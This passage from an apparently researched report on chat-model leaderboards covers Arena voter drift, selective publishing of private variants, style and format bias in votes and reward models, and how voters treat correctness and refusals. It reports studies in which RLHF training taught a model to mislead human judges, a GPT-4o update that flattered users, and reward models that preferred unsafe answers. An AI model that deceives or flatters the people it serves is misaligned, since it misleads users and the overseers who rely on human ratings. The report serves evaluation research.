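Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and seven signs of difficulty. The rise was still 1.63 points a month after these adjustments, and it was 1.30 on easy English prompts with no follow-up questions. Changes to Arena's website did not explain the rise either. But the records contain no text, so prompts may have become more demanding in ways that the adjustments miss.

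A change in who votes explains only part of the result. Among voters whom the team could follow for at least a month, the same person became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The team identified voters by a code derived from their network address, so some codes probably cover a whole household or office. Newcomers also became harsher. For each month later they arrived, their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Chen and colleagues conclude that people judge a chat model against the general state of AI, which kept improving. An average model from August 2024 would have beaten an average model from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet voters rejected both answers slightly more often at the end of the period (20.6%) than at the start (19.4%).

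Rising standards hardly affected which model won. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decided votes showed no trend, and the data rule out a change of more than about two points. The share had fallen during 2023, but few people voted in those months. Arena's ranking depends on which model wins, so rising standards are probably not a major reason why it disagrees with benchmarks.

Drift is a more serious problem for labels that call a single answer good or bad. An answer that passed in 2023 might fail in 2024, and a reward model trained on both years' labels would learn from two standards. Chen and colleagues suggest having people regularly re-judge pairs of unchanged models and subtracting the drift. When they estimated each model's drift from the votes on other models, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

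### Publishing the best of several variants

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues recorded battles on Arena and looked for unreleased models that companies were testing under cover names. They traced 27 to Meta, before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to a university. The companies saw each variant's rating privately and were free to publish only the best.

This would inflate ratings even if the variants were equally good. Suppose every variant has a true rating of 1,200, and chance in the voting gives each measured rating a standard error of 10 points. A single variant will be rated 1,200 on average. The highest of two will average about 1,206, the highest of ten about 1,215, and the highest of 27 about 1,220. On Arena's text board in November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so gaining 20 points by luck would move a model up several places.

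Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice, under two names. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1,059 and 1,097. Arena correctly objects that the intervals around the identical copies' ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

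The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and estimated a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

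The gain depends on how much the variants' measured ratings vary. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena points out that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. LMArena's own figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what random variation in the votes would produce if the variants were equally good.

Real variants usually differ. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and voting noise adds a standard error of 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then appear about 28 points better than the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, which new votes will gradually remove, and half is real. LMArena regards the real half as a benefit because the site has helped a company find its best model. But the votes only show which variant Arena's visitors like best on the prompts they type,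 and more votes of the same kind won't show whether other users would choose it too.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Companies also learn what Arena's visitors ask, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model. It collects more prompts when its models appear in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

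One month's Arena prompts are useful for training because visitors submit some of them again the next month. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much such data could help by training three copies of a seven-billion-parameter language model on equally large sets of examples, varying only the share that came from Arena battles. They tested the models on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

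| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms. If people voted the way GPT-4o did, this gain would be worth about 200 rating points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The MMLU result is weak support for this, because a model can learn to write much more helpful answers without learning new facts. A better test would use open-ended prompts from people who don't visit Arena.

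LMArena replies that the experiment isn't evidence about Arena itself, since no person voted. LMArena is right that nobody has shown a 112% gain on the real leaderboard. The closest evidence from human votes is PPE's training experiment, in which seven of every eight training prompts came from Arena and the best chat model gained 38 points. That experiment had no comparison group trained on other prompts, so we can't tell how much the source of the prompts contributed to the gain.

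### Arena's reply and the rules since

LMArena also disputed several of the paper's factual claims. It said open models had received 40.9% of the site's battles, not the 8.8% in the paper. The revised paper gives 8.9% for models whose developers publish everything and 29.7% for those with only downloadable weights. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The paper calls private testing an unstated policy, but LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had announced in March 2024 that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. LMSYS would share the results with them privately, along with up to 20% of the votes. After the criticism, LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy was unclear about this. It also denied favouring large companies, and said it had tested nine unreleased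 models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the company |
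| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota; Arena may retire a model when, for example, a newer version exists |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list names every model that has left battle mode |

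Arena made another change that reduces the role of luck. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's rating as preliminary if the company tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. Previously, votes from the private test could count towards the first published rating without any warning to readers.

The preliminary mark does not stop companies from training models for Arena's prompts and voters. The policy still says that Arena shares conversations from private tests with companies to help them improve their models. This may well improve their products, but it also gives them more material for tuning models to the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept its central criticism of private testing.

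### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a chat model with downloadable weights. In its announcement, Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. It added that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the site expected from companies, and promised to update the rules.

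Meta said it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But readers could not tell from the label that the rated model was unavailable for download.

LMArena then tested the public version. According to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. Meta did not publish how it had customised the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell how much of its success came from better answers and how much from a style that voters liked.

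The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a leaderboard rating before its model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This rule prevents a company from advertising one model with another's rating, but the company may still tune the model it releases to Arena's voters.

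## How length, formatting and tone affect both measures

Arena's voters tend to choose the longer and more heavily formatted answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 50,000 Arena votes. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160, and lists appeared in 39% of the winners and 32% of the losers. On Scale AI's rival leaderboard, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other one, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

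These figures don't show that people like length for its own sake, because longer answers may also be better.

### Length as a confounder and as a mediator

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. Two models answer 100 °C, but one adds three paragraphs about the history of the thermometer, and the user votes for it because it looks more thorough. Length is a confounder here, which is a factor connected with two other things that makes the link between them look stronger or weaker than it is. If a company's models write long answers and also tend to be accurate, some of the votes they win for length will look like votes for accuracy.

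Another user asks how to repot an orchid. One answer is longer because it explains how to find and cut off dead roots, and the user votes for it because of that explanation. Here length is a mediator, a step through which a cause (more complete advice) produces its effect (a vote). Adjusting for a mediator removes part of what the comparison was meant to measure, rather than making the comparison fairer as adjusting for a confounder does.

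Votes alone don't show whether a longer answer won because of padding or useful detail, and a single answer can easily contain both. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced Arena's style adjustment, treats length as a confounder but concedes that this choice is partly a matter of interpretation.

### How style control works

Style control adds terms for differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula, in which s is a model's strength:

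P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A) − c₁z₁ − c₂z₂ − c₃z₃ − c₄z₄))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each c is a coefficient that says how strongly that feature goes with winning. LMSYS started with four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. (The last three are elements of Markdown, the simple markup that chat models use for formatting.) For length, the difference is

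z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens get a z of 0.02 because a reader would hardly notice the gap, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that their coefficients can be compared.

The fit estimates the models' strengths and the four coefficients together from the same votes. The strengths become the style-controlled ratings, which estimate how the models would do against each other if their answers had the same length and formatting.

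For example, suppose two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 300 tokens, and the length coefficient is 0.8, an invented value. Without the rescaling, z is 300/900, or one third, and the length term is 0.8/3 = 0.27. The longer answer then wins about 57% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 46 Arena points. If the first model always wrote twice as much as the second, an ordinary rating would put it 46 points ahead, while a style-controlled rating would score the two equally.

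The fit can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers only because the length gap between the same two models varies from prompt to prompt. The length coefficient goes up if model A wins more often on prompts where its answer is much longer than model B's. If A wins equally often whatever the gap, the coefficient stays near zero and A keeps its full lead.

### What style control changed

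In the first results, from August 2024, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If one unit on the rescaled measure is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong.

The three formatting features look more important when the fit leaves out length. The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists, so the coefficient includes part of the effect of length.

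The table shows how five models' ranks changed. Several models can share a rank because LMSYS treated models with overlapping intervals as tied.

| Chat model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

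GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked level with much larger ones, fell by five and twelve places. LMSYS announced that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same with both controls. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, yet Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when the ranking controlled for formatting and only two when it controlled for length. A model's change in rank depends on how unusual its style is and how close its neighbours' scores are, as well as on the coefficient, which describes the average battle.

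Later estimates of the length coefficient are broadly similar. Arena repeated the fit in April 2025 and got 0.238, and LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected its own votes in two stages and estimated 0.17 in one and 0.39 in the other. Both 95% intervals are wide (−0.04 to 0.37 and 0.24 to 0.56) and include Arena's original value.

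Style control is now the default on Arena's main board, and *RSI Arena* dates the change to May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025, Arena reported that style had different effects on the search board, and it went back to ratings without style control as the default there while it studied them.

### Emoji, tone and other features

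In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to the fit. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and Meta's experimental chat-optimised version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the resulting ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more neutrally, rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect which models write enthusiastically and how long their answers are. After controlling for the model and the other features, the coefficients for tone were small, from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one, and the coefficient for emoji was practically zero (−0.004). Maverick's many emoji therefore probably did little by themselves to raise its rating, and the length of its answers is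 more likely to have helped.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, and even beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena's example of a very negative answer may suggest why. Asked when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, the model replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. A blunt answer to a question like that is also correct, so tone is hard to separate from content. A very positive tone can also become flattery.

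*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Length, bold text and lists occurred together so often that their separate effects were hard to estimate. The two most stable results were for bold text and varied vocabulary. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, and the same increase in vocabulary variety raised them by 17%. For a model that would otherwise win half its votes, those increases would raise its share to about 53% and 54%, respectively.

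Small effects like these can still reorder a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure together, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. But a varied vocabulary may well come from an answer that covers more material, and readability is close to what many people mean by good writing. It is much less clear that a ranking should adjust for vocabulary and readability than for headers.

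Scale AI controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. With this control alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers dropped from second place to seventh. The adjustment removes any credit users give for the wait itself, but it may also remove credit for real improvements, because reasoning takes time.

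### Format bias in judges and reward models

Language models that compare answers often have stronger formatting preferences than people do. Zhang and colleagues examined comparisons by GPT-4 and found bold text in 43% of the preferred answers and 17% of the others. In the Arena votes, the figures were 8% and 5%. The two sets contain different answers, so the contrast is rough.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on several judges and reward models. For each formatting feature, such as a list, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. A judge with no format bias should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

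| Judge or reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Prefers emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

Some of these models ranked near the top of the original RewardBench, so a high score there did not rule out a strong format bias. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data designed to remove several biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

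Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and then repeated the training after adding a few biased pairs, in which only the chosen answer had the feature. The original reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or roughly 100 pairs, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

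The 57.5% also suggests that filtering the data does not completely remove a bias, since that reward model was trained on no examples with bold text. After DPO training with the biased reward models, a chat model wrote more bold text and lists than before.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models also favour paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

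One way to correct a judge for length resembles style control. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chat model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled version fits a regression to GPT-4's verdicts that includes the difference in length between the two answers as an input, then calculates what the verdicts would have been if that difference were zero. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

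Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts brought them closer to Arena votes, even though Arena did not yet adjust for style at the time and length still influenced those votes. This is probably because GPT-4 gave length more weight than voters did, so removing the effect entirely matched their preferences better than leaving it in.

### Benchmarks that hold style equal

RM-Bench (2024) tests whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer regardless of its style. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles, ranging from short and plain to long and formatted. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes the hardest setting, which uses only the three combinations where the correct answer is plainer than the incorrect one.

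Scoring each setting separately matters because an average can hide a bias. A reward model that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, gets 100% on the three easy combinations, 50% on the three equal ones and 0% on the three hard ones. Its average is 50%, the same as that of a reward model that guesses every time, but training with it would produce a very different chat model.

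*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that the bias no longer always favours longer answers. The paper tested five reward models on school mathematics problems that had both concise and wordy correct solutions. A language model produced the wordy versions by expanding each solution to at least two or three times its length while keeping the answer the same. The last column gives the results after the paper's own correction for length bias.

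| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, an older reward model, did much better when the correct solution was wordy, while the other four models did better when it was concise. Their developers may have overcorrected for the well-known bias towards long answers, or the wordy rewrites may have been worse solutions.

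DeBERTa and the AllenAI model average 67% and 69% across the two conditions, so a benchmark with equal numbers of items from each condition would rate them about the same. In training, DeBERTa would tend to make a policy's answers longer and the AllenAI model would tend to make them shorter. The correction helped the AllenAI model a great deal with wordy solutions and did not make it worse with concise ones. DeBERTa fell to slightly below chance in both conditions after the correction, which suggests that its 84% came almost entirely from length.

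### How much style explains the disagreement

If style influences votes, a benchmark that neutralises style must disagree with those votes to some extent. Suppose voters choose the answer with better content in 60% of battles and the one with the nicer layout in the other 40%, and that content and layout are unrelated. A reward model that always picks the better content matches 80% of the votes, because it agrees with all of the first group and, by chance, half of the second. A reward model that makes the same trade-off as the voters matches 100%.

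On a benchmark with the same mix of items, except that the answer with better content always has the plainer layout, the first reward model would score 100% and the second 60%. Their order would reverse although neither model had changed, and neither result would be a measurement error.

The PPE benchmark by Frick and colleagues shows the same conflict with real votes. Always choosing the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes, but it picked the correct program in only 31% of pairs on coding problems. Agreement with voters also varied by language, from 50% in Italian to 62% in Japanese and 67% in Spanish, though these differences are uncertain because each language has at most a few hundred votes.

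PPE's training experiment suggests that voters' taste for style is not a major reason why accuracy on correct answers predicts the resulting chat models' ratings imperfectly. If it were, the correlation should have been higher with style-controlled ratings, but it hardly changed, going from 0.60 to 0.58. The correlation between ratings and accuracy on human votes fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66. All four figures are calculated from the published averages.

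The small drop for human votes is to be expected if a reward model that predicts votes well has partly learned which styles voters prefer. But a change of 0.05 across nine reward models is far too small to confirm this.

Style therefore explains little of the disagreement in that experiment, but it could explain more elsewhere. All nine chat models started from the same language model and were trained on answers it had generated, which limited how far their styles could diverge. Models on the public leaderboard come from companies with different house styles, and adjusting for style there moved Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth.

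### Whether a leaderboard should adjust for style

Readers have good reasons to value layout. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a table makes five phones easier to compare. Arena picks the models in a battle at random, so an ordinary rating is a fair measure of which model's answers visitors prefer as they stand. That may be the right measure for someone choosing an assistant to use as it comes.

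The main argument for adjusting for style, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content, so training tends to exploit any preference for format first. A leaderboard that rewards style also gives companies a reason to spend effort on it. Developers whose own software sets the length and layout still need to know how good the content is. For example, OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, ranked ninth on Scale AI's leaderboard but rose to fifth when scores were adjusted only for formatting.

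Style control may remove more than the effect of style. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be correct. The estimated effect of length then includes some of the effect of the reasoning.

Using a single coefficient for all models adds to the problem. Suppose model A's long answers earn it 60 points because they contain more of what users need, while model B's equally long answers are padding that earns nothing. A shared coefficient might attribute 30 points to length for both. Style control would then subtract 30 points from each model, even though A deserved its points and B gained none from length. More votes would make the coefficient more precise but wouldn't correct either error.

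A randomised experiment would avoid much of this. Researchers could make several versions of each answer that differ only in length or formatting, much as Zhang and colleagues did for reward models, and show each voter one at random. Any systematic difference in votes would then come from the rewriting, not the model or the prompt. The experiment would need roughly 3,000 votes to detect an effect as small as the one for bold text on Compar:IA, which is very few for a site that has collected more than nine million. LMSYS said in August 2024 that it hoped to run such trials, but LMArena's work on tone in April 2025 still relied on observational data.

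Researchers would need to check the rewritten answers carefully, because it is hard to shorten an answer without losing content, and a longer version may introduce mistakes. The experiment would also measure only how much style affects votes. To find out whether voters are right to care about style, researchers would have to test readers, for example by checking whether people who saw the formatted version understood more or made fewer mistakes when they followed the advice.

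## What a vote for the better answer says about truth and safety

Two answers with the same length and layout can still differ in truth or safety. A benchmark may label an answer as right because its code ran, its facts were correct or it refused a request that called for refusal. A voter on Arena reports which answer they liked, even if they don't know which is correct. This difference matters for the last two premises in the chain from benchmark accuracy to alignment: that voters reward the qualities the benchmark labels as right, and that what voters reward is alignment.

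### How often voters pick the correct answer

In the half of PPE with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues assume that human experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Arena voters usually do, but with many exceptions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines Arena votes from April to July 2025 on mathematics prompts with one definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged whether the answers were correct, and the analysis covers the 2,143 battles on which the two judges agreed.

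Only one answer was correct in 23% of these battles. Voters chose it 74% of the time and otherwise picked the wrong answer or declared a tie. Their mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes, discounts and square roots. Both answers were correct in 67% of the battles, and voters still named a winner in 56% of those. Correctness therefore can't explain about 800 votes in which one correct answer beat another, compared with about 365 in which a correct answer beat an incorrect one.

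At these rates, other qualities can easily decide a ranking. Suppose model A solves 90% of mathematics prompts and model B solves 80%, with independent errors. If voters pick the correct answer 74% of the time when only one is correct, pick the wrong one otherwise, and split evenly on the remaining prompts, A wins 52.4% of the votes. A makes half as many errors as B but leads by only 17 Arena points. B can draw level by winning just over 53% of the battles in which both are correct, for example with friendlier explanations.

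### Confident wording hides errors

A false claim in fluent prose can be hard to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of paid raters to score 900 texts for overall quality and another group to mark whether each contained any of ten kinds of error. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less with one another about factual errors than about refusals, which are easy to spot.

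In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Raters missed errors overall, but they missed more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

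Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality score. Some of this correlation may be deserved, since a good answer can also sound confident. The researchers also concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. But the comparison between raters and researchers concerns errors rather than taste, and it suggests that factuality labels are also unreliable when they come from people who don't look anything up.

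A policy can learn to exploit this weakness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct. On difficult questions from the QuALITY dataset, training with a reward based on Arena data made the model better at convincing people but no better at the task. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24.1%. On programming problems, it rose by 18.3% after training.

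More recent evidence suggests that people resist a persuasive falsehood mainly when they already know the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims in conversation. False arguments worked as well as true ones on people who had little confidence in their first answer, but relatively worse on people who were already confident in the truth. But participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of first answers were both confident and right. True arguments had a larger advantage over false ones when the persuader was human.

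That experiment measured changes in belief, not votes. Still, people often ask a chat model something because they don't know the answer, which is when they are least able to tell whether the response is true. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives a small example from real conversations. Nine of 12 answers with factual claims contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user did better because they were an expert on Italian comics and kept testing the model until it made something up.

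### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its assistant ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its answers were sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

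OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

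Before release, scores on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

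OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, OpenAI commits to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users' reactions look good.

Neither account gives figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed compared with the other changes. But the episode is direct evidence against the premise that whatever people reward is aligned, because users approved of a version that was worse by OpenAI's own standards. Their feedback over the following weekend also contributed to its withdrawal. People may judge a model differently after several days than after one answer, and an Arena vote usually records only the first reaction.

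Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on more than 100,000 comparisons up to June 2026, reports that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. It also reports that their pooled judgments would still teach a model to be sycophantic. Both can be true if people slightly prefer the more flattering of two equally substantial answers, because a model could then score higher by adding flattery to everything it writes.

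### How voters treat refusals

Refusals are the clearest case where a safe answer and a popular one can differ. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 Arena battles by whether they refused, and why. Ethical refusals cite safety, law or morality, while technical refusals cite something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price. Some answers raise an ethical concern but then do what the user asked.

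| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Complies with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

An ethical refusal wins about 14% of votes, excluding ties. A chat model that refuses 5% of prompts and otherwise matches its rivals would therefore win about 48% of non-tied votes. That would lower its rating by roughly 13 points, enough to drop it several places near the top of Arena's text board. Today's models may refuse less often or more tactfully than the ones Pasch studied, so the current penalty could be smaller.

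The penalty for technical refusals matters for honesty because admitting ignorance is often honest. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with hallucinations (answers with made-up content), and least with refusals.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found the same aversion without looking for it. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of winning when length was equal. On Arena, after they removed questions with objectively correct answers, refusing the request had the largest effect, cutting the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Avoiding sexual content cut it by 14 points.

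The raters behind HH-RLHF, a dataset collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, showed the opposite preference. They were 14 points less likely to choose an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model can be trained both to favour and to penalise the same behaviour.

Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety items of *RewardBench 2*. It scored 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which means it had learned to rate unsafe answers above safe ones. The team then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that most clearly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer. This raised the safety score to 46.2% without a measurable loss in the other domains.

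When Movva and colleagues applied the same correction to Arena-style ratings, recalculating them with reversed labels, 16 of 30 chat models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places.

Neither of these studies was an experiment, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch's result has no causal adjustment. The objection is fair but limited, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt and Pasch controlled for which models were competing. Kireyev instead relied on the fact that a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils a nearly identical one, partly by chance, and used logs of ordinary conversations to compare how often users sent another message in the two cases. Refusals reduced this by 3 to 17 percentage points for about half of the models with precise estimates,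 and had no clear effect for the rest. People may therefore tolerate refusals better in ordinary use than when they see another model's answer beside the refusal.

Voters and benchmark builders may also be judging different things. A safety label depends mainly on what the user asked for. But in a user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded accounted for 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, and the user's intent for 0.04%.

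### The conversations that PPE left out

PPE used OpenAI's moderation tool to filter out harmful conversations, which keeps most of this disagreement out of its vote data. Pasch ran OpenAI's tool on the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals, and it flagged 30%. The other 70% included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A filter like PPE's therefore removes many requests that a model has good reason to refuse, but keeps many that it should have answered.

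Two reward models could differ only when a user asks for help with a crime, with one scoring a refusal higher and the other scoring the instructions higher. Both could get the same accuracy on PPE's votes, and the benchmark's checkable prompts would not distinguish them either, because none of them test safety. Accuracy on votes may predict the rating of a chat model trained with the reward model, but it is not evidence that the chat model will be safe.

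Keeping the flagged conversations would not have solved the problem. If voters prefer the unsafe answer, as Movva and colleagues found, a benchmark labeled by votes would score reward models higher for preferring it too. Frick and colleagues would have needed a second kind of label for those conversations.

### A user who wants to hear that they can stop their tablets

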